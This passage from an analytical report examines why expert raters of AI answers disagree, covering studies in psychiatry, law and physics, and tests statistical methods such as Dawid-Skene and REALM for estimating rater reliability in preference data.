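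Splitting the scale would help separate the two explanations. Psychiatrists would surely agree on whether a reply says it comes from an AI. They might still disagree about how much that matters, but the developer could then decide that openly. Averaging the scores hides that decision. A 4 and a 2 average to 3, which on this rubric means a partial disclaimer in a slightly bossy reply, and neither psychiatrist described the reply that way.

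The harm scores don't match the philosophies well. On Jafari and colleagues' rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores rated the replies safest. Jafari and colleagues instead interpret those scores as a sign that C considered the replies the most harmful, which would match C's strictness elsewhere. But if C had used the scale backwards, C would have thought that nearly every reply could lead to death or serious decline, which is hard to believe. B, whose stated priority was engagement, gave the lowest safety scores.

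The researchers also report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for boundaries, and take it to mean that when one rater scored a reply high, the others scored it low. A constant difference in strictness can also produce a negative alpha. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, alpha is close to −1, even though they never rank two replies in opposite order. Strictness matters less when raters compare two replies, because it affects both equally. These figures may overstate how much the psychiatrists would disagree in ordinary preference data, although C would have had to call most pairs a tie on boundaries.

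The panel also had only one psychiatrist per philosophy, so the experiment can't separate the effects of a philosophy from one person's habits. No one rated the same reply twice, so it doesn't show how consistent each psychiatrist was. The researchers recommend that raters declare their clinical approach before they start. With several raters per approach, this would also test whether differences in approach explain the disagreement. If they do, psychiatrists who share an approach should agree with each other more than with the rest.

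A larger panel of doctors showed similar disagreement. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will or discharge them. Agreement was low (kappa = 0.244), and in 24 cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes. The researchers had designed the dilemmas so that both options were medically reasonable, so these results are weak evidence of how often doctors disagree in general.

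Chandak and colleagues then estimated how much weight each physician gave to the patient's wishes, the patient's interests, avoiding harm, and fairness. They could rule out equal weights for only 11 of the 25 physicians. Fifty decisions may be too few to detect modest differences, but the result suggests caution about attributing a distinct philosophy to someone based on their ratings and an interview.

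### Errors, standards and narrow fields

Experts can disagree because one of them missed an error, because they apply different standards, or because the question falls outside one expert's specialty. The scores look the same in each case, so developers also need to know why the experts disagreed.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) recorded experts discussing their disagreements. Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. A language model sorted the disagreements by cause.

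| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the prompt | 5% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They expected different results, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% |
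| Other | 19% |

A colleague can correct a rater's misreading by pointing to the text. An expert can also point out a factual error that the others missed, such as the claim about blood thinners that Xu and colleagues' specialist caught. If raters see each other's written reasons, such a discovery may change the majority's verdict.

Experts who know the same facts and have read each other's reasons can still disagree because their standards differ, for example when they weigh importance and novelty differently. In such cases a developer has to choose a standard or let the model present both views, because training exaggerates slim majorities. If 55% of physicians prefer one of two treatments, a model fully trained with the settings from the earlier examples would recommend that treatment 88% of the time.

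Not knowing earlier work is a gap in expertise that a broad job title can hide. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research problems in theoretical physics. They doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them, and think one expert might struggle to attempt all the problems even in a single area, such as quantum field theory. Nvidia's requirement of a relevant degree would be far too loose for questions like these. If disagreement falls when only people from the exact field vote, the gap in expertise was probably the cause.

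None of these causes explains the largest group in the table, different expectations about results. One of the researchers is presumably right about whether a technique will generalise, but nobody will know which until someone tries it.

Discussion did less to produce agreement than Baig and colleagues' summary suggests. They compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair, so researchers could not raise the figure by persuading their own partners. They report that agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% after, but the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, all among researchers who said they were strongly confident. Agreement among strongly confident researchers was already 59% before discussion. Across all confidence levels, agreement went from 53% to 49%, and chance agreement would be 50%. The strongly confident researchers may have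 known the topic, or may have been judging proposals that were clearly good or bad.

### Rating whole answers or single sentences

Changing the task can affect the results as much as changing the experts. For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to rate answers to 100 questions from patients on K Health, a medical platform. Each question had one answer by the platform's doctors, one by GPT-4 and one by Llama 3.1. The physicians rated the whole answer in one format and up to six of its sentences separately in the other. The table shows the average correctness scores, out of 1.

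| Written by | Average length in tokens | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The answers written by doctors ranked last when the physicians rated whole answers and first when they rated individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the physicians mistook length and elaboration for correctness, and that rating one sentence at a time prevented this.

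Length alone is a weak explanation for the scores, because GPT-4's answers were only 17% longer than the doctors' and Llama's were 60% longer, yet both models scored about the same. The models' more elaborate style could have impressed the physicians. The physicians may also have had a good reason to mark down some short answers, because an answer can mislead by leaving something out. For example, advice about a painkiller may contain no false sentence but fail to mention the danger to people with stomach ulcers. The study had a separate score for communicating risks, but a physician judging a whole answer could easily have let the omission affect the correctness score too.

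Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for sentences, but agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, presumably because physicians need the whole answer to judge whether it addresses the question. The increase for correctness may be partly an artefact of the statistic, Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance would spread ratings evenly over the categories. Two people who each marked a random 95% of sentences correct would have a kappa of about 0.86, and the physicians rated nearly all the sentences correct.

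Sentence ratings took almost twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer rather than 239. Bologna and colleagues therefore recommend rating only three sentences per answer, which gave similar results. A sample of three is reasonable for comparing the average quality of two models, but risky for labelling individual answers. If an eight-sentence answer contains one dangerous sentence, a random sample of three will miss it 62.5% of the time.

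The physicians' specialties may have added to the disagreement. Most questions were about primary care, but some raters specialized in pathology, radiology or surgery. The researchers also warn that some of the credentials they checked could have been outdated or false.

### Rubrics or direct preferences in law

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether lawyers judge better by scoring answers against a detailed rubric or by choosing between two answers. They recruited 51 lawyers in the United States with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at large law firms and contributed through pro bono programmes, and the data company Snorkel AI supplied the other 40. The 30 tasks resembled work at large law firms, such as outlining a reply brief that defends a motion to dismiss against the plaintiff's counterarguments.

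Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three quality levels, following instructions to make its analysis excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 direct comparisons without knowing the levels.

When the lawyers compared answers directly, they preferred the higher-quality one 66.9% of the time. When they used rubrics, the better answer received the higher score in 54.2% of cases, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring a single answer took 4.7. Rubrics often failed to separate the quality levels because about three quarters of the scores on individual criteria were tied.

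Pooling the lawyers' judgments widened the gap between comparisons and rubrics. Their combined ranking correlated with the intended one at an average of 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. Each pair of quality levels had about 17 comparisons per task. If each comparison is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling also strengthens a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers, and the higher-quality answer was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons.

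Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons after Claude had rewritten the lower-quality answers to be longer than the excellent ones. The excellent answers' share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the share for answers of equal length would be the midpoint, 57%. Length would then account for about 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage over chance (confidence interval roughly 44% to 94%).

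The lawyers weren't necessarily wrong to prefer the longer answers, since the rewritten ones may have contained more useful analysis. But the experiment no longer gives a clear reason to prefer comparisons to rubrics. Nobody repeated the length reversal with rubrics, so it is unknown which method would do better on answers of equal length. The quality levels also came from instructions to a model. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences between levels realistic, but they were not large. When asked to pick the better of two answers, GPT-5.4 preferred excellent answers to good ones 69% of the time, and good answers to intermediate ones 67% of the time.

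A rubric lets a reviewer see which criterion an answer failed. For preference data, a developer could use a short rubric to check specific points of law, then ask raters to compare the answers on everything else.

Unlike Google's Gemini raters, the lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise, but they could not skip a task merely to avoid one of the rating methods. They skipped a memo about employee share awards in a merger 18.9% of the time and never skipped an analysis of conflicts between trial documents. Even experienced lawyers evidently did not feel qualified for every legal question.

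### When the answer is better than the answer key

In theoretical physics, experts can often settle a disagreement by checking the calculation. Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for unpublished problems with known answers. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the problems and at first marked several of its answers wrong. The physicists then rechecked their own solutions and found that, in each of these cases, they had made a subtle error and the model was right. Under the corrected key, the model solved 49 of the 50 problems.

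The team also found two problems that did not fully specify which mathematical conventions to use, and changed the answer key to accept more than one answer for them. So experts can disagree even on a question that asks for a single number, without any of them having made a mistake.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose that experts get 5% of problems wrong, and that the model's errors are independent of theirs and never lead to the same wrong answer. If the model gets 30% wrong, the expert is wrong and the model right in about 10% of their disagreements. If the model gets only 2% wrong, that share rises to 71%, and training on the uncorrected key would penalise a correct answer in most disagreements. It makes sense to send these disagreements back to the expert before using them, as the physicists did.

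Research proposals offer no such check. To build their test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Different people had often scored the two proposals in a pair, so this estimate compares one person's score for the first with another's for the second. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

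The 77% that the paper calls human accuracy measures agreement with a colleague's opinion. Two equally accurate researchers who make independent errors would agree 77% of the time if each were right about 87% of the time. If they share mistaken assumptions, they could agree just as often but be right much less often. The figure also applies only to pairs that one researcher considered clear-cut, so it is weak evidence of how well researchers would choose between two similar proposals.

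The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. Some of the mismatches were probably real errors, since it gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the prompt, despite instructions in the rubric not to. But a model with better judgment than the researchers would also lose points whenever it disagreed with a mistaken label. Carrying out both proposals in a pair would provide better evidence, but the human-written proposals they were based on each called for about four months of work by one or two people.

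## Estimating which raters can judge

Developers often can't verify a rater's credentials. Statistical methods can instead estimate from the ratings themselves which raters tend to be right, and give their votes more weight. If this worked well on preference data, a developer could recruit a mixed pool of raters and use software to identify the specialists.

### From patient records to paired comparisons

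The idea comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating error rates in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. The method starts with guesses at the true answers, often the majority vote, and calculates how often each rater disagrees with them. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to raters with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

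For a choice between two options, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln[p / (1 − p)]. An accuracy of 90% gives a weight of 2.20, 70% gives 0.85, and 50% gives zero. Below 50% the weight is negative, so the method counts the rater's vote for one answer as evidence for the other.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, extended the idea to paired comparisons. Their model, Crowd-BT, adds a quality score η for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

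P(rater picks A) = η × P(A over B) + (1 − η) × P(B over A)

A rater with η = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 reverses them. According to *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the model estimates the items' scores and the raters' quality together but needs some gold labels to set its starting values.

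Shejole and colleagues developed a method that needs no gold labels and tested it on two sets of real comparisons. When workers judged which of two faces was older, the method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for the plain Bradley-Terry model. When they judged the difficulty of reading passages, it ordered 69.6% correctly, compared with 68.0% for Bradley-Terry and 70.0% for Crowd-BT. Its advantage was much larger after the researchers added artificial raters who clicked at random or reversed their answers.

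The average photograph in these data appeared in about 55 comparisons, whereas an answer in a preference dataset often appears in only one pair, judged by a few people. In simulations, methods that estimate reliability did worse as each worker made fewer comparisons.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to preference data and gave less weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed. With one Llama model and direct preference optimization, the win rate on a test of difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. With a Qwen model, it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Models judged which responses won, so these results don't show whether the revised labels were more often correct.

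In one dataset, which had 227 raters, some raters had judged so few pairs that their reliability scores were unstable. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, did not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed in the same position as one person. Estimating reliability later requires keeping an anonymous identifier for each rater.

### How REALM learns a rater's reliability

*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) estimates each rater's reliability while training the language model, instead of cleaning the labels beforehand. The method needs only the labels and an identifier for each rater. It works even when each item has only one label, which leaves majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method with nothing to combine.

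REALM assumes that rater i gives label y to prompt Q with probability

P(y | Q, i) = βᵢ P_θ(y | Q) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

K is the number of possible labels. P_θ(y | Q) is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to label y. βᵢ is the rater's expertise, from 0 to 1. The formula describes a rater who follows the model's probabilities with probability βᵢ and otherwise picks a label at random. To keep βᵢ between 0 and 1, the program computes it as 1 / [1 + exp(−ωᵢ)] and adjusts ωᵢ, which can be any number.

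The training penalty is the sum of −ln P(y | Q, i) over all the labels. The program lowers it by adjusting θ and every ωᵢ together. If every βᵢ were 1, this would be ordinary training.

Suppose a question has four options, and the model currently gives option b a probability of 70% and each other option 10%. Two raters each have an expertise of 0.5. One picks b and the other picks c. The table shows one update with these numbers.

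| Quantity | Rater who picks b | Rater who picks c |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label, P(y given Q, i) | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.475 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.175 |
| Change in ln P per unit of ω | +0.24 | −0.21 |
| Expertise after a step of size 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Label's pull on the model, compared with ordinary training | 74% | 29% |

The second row is β(1 − β)(P_θ − 1/K) / P, and the last is βP_θ / P. A rater's estimated expertise rises when the model assigns their label a probability above 1/K and falls when the probability is lower. REALM therefore gives higher estimates to raters who agree with the model, which is being trained on those raters' labels.

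### Results on real and simulated labels

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four collections of real labels. The table shows accuracy for a model with 250 million parameters. The "best alternative" is the best of ordinary training, majority voting, and Dawid and Skene's method.

| Task | One label per item: ordinary training | One label: REALM | All labels: best alternative | All labels: REALM |
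|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a comment a personal attack? | 84.7% | 92.4% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Is a comment toxic, neutral or healthy? | 63.7% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 84.2% | 87.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Which of seven emotions does a comment express? | 62.1% | 62.5% | 61.6% | 61.5% |

Over the first three tasks and two model sizes, REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points. However, the researchers had kept only the raters who agreed most and least with the gold labels, such as the top 150 and bottom 150 for personal attacks. That selection makes good and bad raters easier to tell apart than in an ordinary pool. On the emotion task, where all the raters were trained and similarly good, REALM made almost no difference.

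The researchers also tested REALM with simulated raters on five multiple-choice tests covering science, riddles, everyday physics and biomedical research. In the hardest version, one rater was right 90% of the time, two were right 10% of the time, and each question had only one label. Across 162 combinations of test, model size, raters and errors, REALM beat ordinary training in 152, by an average of 5 points. Seven of the ten exceptions came from the biomedical test, which had only 450 training examples.

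The physics test, PIQA, is the most relevant to preference data because its questions have two options. With the hardest mix of raters, the largest model scored 26.3% after ordinary training and 76.5% with REALM, close to the 77.8% it reached with correct labels. Ghiasvand and colleagues describe the two bad raters as nearly random, but a rater who is right 10% of the time on two-option questions nearly always chooses the wrong answer. Only 37% of the training labels were correct, and ordinary training taught the model to give wrong answers.

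REALM's formula would fit these labels better if it treated the two bad raters as experts. REALM probably avoided this because it started from Flan-T5, a Google model already trained on a wide range of tasks. If Flan-T5 could already answer some of the questions, its answers would have matched the good rater's labels more often from the beginning. Ghiasvand and colleagues' tuning results support this explanation. The 250-million-parameter model reached 66% on PIQA when expertise scores could change quickly, but only 41% when they changed slowly and it learned the bad labels first. With nine bad raters and one good one, even the faster version scored 43.6%, worse than guessing.

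Some of the other PIQA results are doubtful. The researchers varied how errors were spread among the wrong options, which should make no difference on PIQA because each question has only one wrong option. Yet the same model scored 46% after ordinary training with one kind of error and 65% with another. Their formula for "systematic" errors sometimes returns the correct answer when there are two options, which could explain the difference.

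### Adapting REALM to preference pairs

REALM does classification, in which every item has the same kind of label. For preference pairs, the obvious adaptation is to set K to 2 and replace the model's label probability with the Bradley-Terry probability:

P(rater i picks A) = βᵢ / [1 + exp(−d)] + (1 − βᵢ) / 2

As before, d is the difference between the reward model's scores for A and B. Nobody has tested this version in the REALM project, and three things would make it harder.

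Ghiasvand and colleagues found that raters' expertise is hard to estimate when questions have two options, because it is harder to tell raters who follow the model from raters who guess. On PIQA, they estimated the good rater's expertise at only 0.28 with the hardest mix of raters.

A reward model also lacks the head start that Flan-T5 probably had. Its new last layer produces meaningless scores before training, so its early agreement with a rater is no evidence that the rater is right. The underlying model may also have little ability in a language such as Wolof.

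Finally, the formula assumes that unreliable raters guess. Raters who can't check an answer often follow its style instead. This could make them right only 30% of the time, which the formula can't represent. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) comes closer because its model, as Shejole and colleagues describe it, assumes that raters sometimes follow irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen. A developer could use length and formatting as the features, which would discount agreement that comes from a shared liking for long answers. Confidence and fluency are harder to measure.

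### When the specialist is outvoted

Take pairs in which the fluent answer is wrong, and use the accuracies from the earlier mixed-pool example, 30% for unqualified raters and 90% for specialists. If raters err independently, two unqualified raters agree 58% of the time, as before. A specialist and an unqualified rater are both right or both wrong much less often:

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34

A method that weights raters by how often they agree with others will therefore give the specialist less weight. Nvidia's filter, which kept the three closest scores, could similarly discard the specialist's score on individual pairs.

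Dawid and Skene's method can even estimate that a specialist is usually wrong. Suppose two unqualified raters, each correct 30% of the time, and a specialist, correct 90% of the time, judge every pair. These accuracies produce the agreement rates above, but so do accuracies of 70%, 70% and 10%. Both sets fit the votes equally well, because swapping right and wrong turns one into the other. If the method starts from the majority vote, which is correct 47% of the time here, it will tend to settle on the second, false set.

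The specialist's weight is then ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. The two unqualified raters have a weight of 0.85 each, or 1.69 together, so they can't outweigh the specialist. The method always chooses the answer that the specialist rejected and is right 10% of the time, far less often than a plain majority vote would have been.

Real datasets also contain pairs in which the fluent answer is correct. Suppose these make up four fifths of the data, and each of the three raters gets 90% of them right. The table compares the raters' true overall accuracy with what Dawid and Skene's method would estimate from a very large number of votes.

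| Pairs in the data | Unqualified: true, estimated | Specialist: true, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent answer always wrong | 30%, 70% | 90%, 10% |
| Fluent answer wrong in one pair of five | 78%, 87% | 90%, 80% |

In the mixed data, the estimates no longer reverse right and wrong, but they still rank the specialist last. The method assumes that raters' errors are independent, so when the unqualified raters make the same mistake on the same fluent answers, their agreement raises their estimated accuracy.

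Simulations show the same failure. Ghiasvand and colleagues ran Dawid and Skene's method on OpenBookQA, a four-option science test, with one good rater and two bad ones labelling every question. Their settings imply that the bad raters would agree with each other 28% of the time and with the good one 12% of the time. A model trained on the resulting labels scored 19.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing and the 43.0% scored by a model trained on majority-vote labels. REALM reached 56.6%, probably again because its model could already answer some science questions.

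Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, used simulated comparisons to test a method that gives each rater a trust score, which can be negative. The method learned the correct ranking in all 200 runs when three raters were reliable and one tended to reverse the right answer, but never when one was reliable and three tended to reverse it. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that the method follows the majority and can't guarantee correctness.

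Ghafouri and colleagues suggest instead weighting raters by how consistent they are with themselves. Specialists then don't lose weight for disagreeing with the majority, but raters who are consistently wrong can also get a high weight.

### Choosing whom to ask

Developers can also use reliability estimates to choose who receives the next prompt. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) examined how much a developer could gain by choosing raters well. In their formulation, a rater's reliability depends on the items being compared, so the same person can be an expert on one comparison and a novice on another.

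They tested this with four simulated teachers, each most reliable in a different area, who compared clips of a simulated robot. On a walking task with a maximum score of 1,000, the robot averaged 259 when a random teacher judged each pair and 890 when the most reliable one did. On a pole-balancing task, the averages were 396 and 756, though there were only five runs and results varied widely.

Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's area. Choosing similar clips to compare made these cases rarer. This raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580, perhaps because the robot learned little from very similar clips.

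The program in these experiments knew each teacher's true reliability. The results therefore show how much good routing could help, but not how to find the right person. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say that real human expertise isn't directly observable. Routing by a bad estimate could make matters worse, because a specialist whom the software underrates would get fewer prompts and so fewer chances to correct the estimate.

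### Gold labels, topics and audits

Gold labels can break the tie between the two explanations of the votes. A specialist's correct choice on a gold pair is nine times as likely under the true explanation (90%) as under the false one (10%). In another field, the 2026 paper *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* used 400 human gold labels to set the starting values for Dawid and Skene's method.

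Ten gold pairs can be enough to separate specialists from unqualified raters in the example, if the fluent answer is wrong in all ten. With a pass mark of seven, 99% of specialists and 1% of unqualified raters would pass. If the fluent answer were wrong in only one gold pair in five, as in the mixed data, 84% of unqualified raters would pass. The pairs also have to match the language and subject of the real prompts, since a test on Hausa grammar doesn't show who understands drug interactions.

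When there are only a few qualified speakers, one of them has to help write the gold pairs, and the developer can't use those pairs to test that person. A subject specialist who doesn't know the language can reduce the speaker's work by writing a correct answer and a fluent wrong one in English for the speaker to translate. The developer will also need new pairs regularly, because raters in a small group may know each other and share the answers.

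Estimating each rater's reliability separately by topic avoids assuming that a good cardiologist can judge answers about tax law. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this by giving each rater a separate expertise score for each of three tests. When each rater was reliable on only one test, the largest model scored 61.4% with REALM and 54.9% with ordinary training. They suggest a later version could estimate expertise from the content of each prompt instead of from fixed topics.

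Scoring raters separately on each topic takes more data. A rater who has judged 200 pairs across 20 topics has judged an average of only ten per topic, too few for a precise estimate. Splitting by topic can also isolate the pairs on which unqualified raters outnumber specialists, which reverses the estimates again, as in the table's first row, unless each topic has its own gold labels. In a small language, the developer may have to use a few broad topics and ask raters which ones they know. If a topic has only two raters, their agreement rate is a single number and can't determine both of their accuracies.

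Audits by a second specialist cost less if the developer concentrates on pairs where the first specialist disagreed with everyone else. In the mixed data, that happens on 16% of pairs, and the specialist is right on 59% of them. If an equally accurate second specialist independently makes the same choice, the chance that they are right rises to 93%. The second specialist shouldn't see the earlier votes, and should explain the choice so that the developer can tell a factual error from a difference in standards.

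This requires at least two qualified people, and in a language with very few speakers, both may have learned the same mistakes from the same teacher. If there is only one qualified speaker, a subject specialist can check the facts in a translation, but only the speaker can judge the language. Asking the speaker again a month later would catch careless mistakes, but not gaps in knowledge. The developer should record that the label depends on one person's judgment, so that a later speaker can review it.
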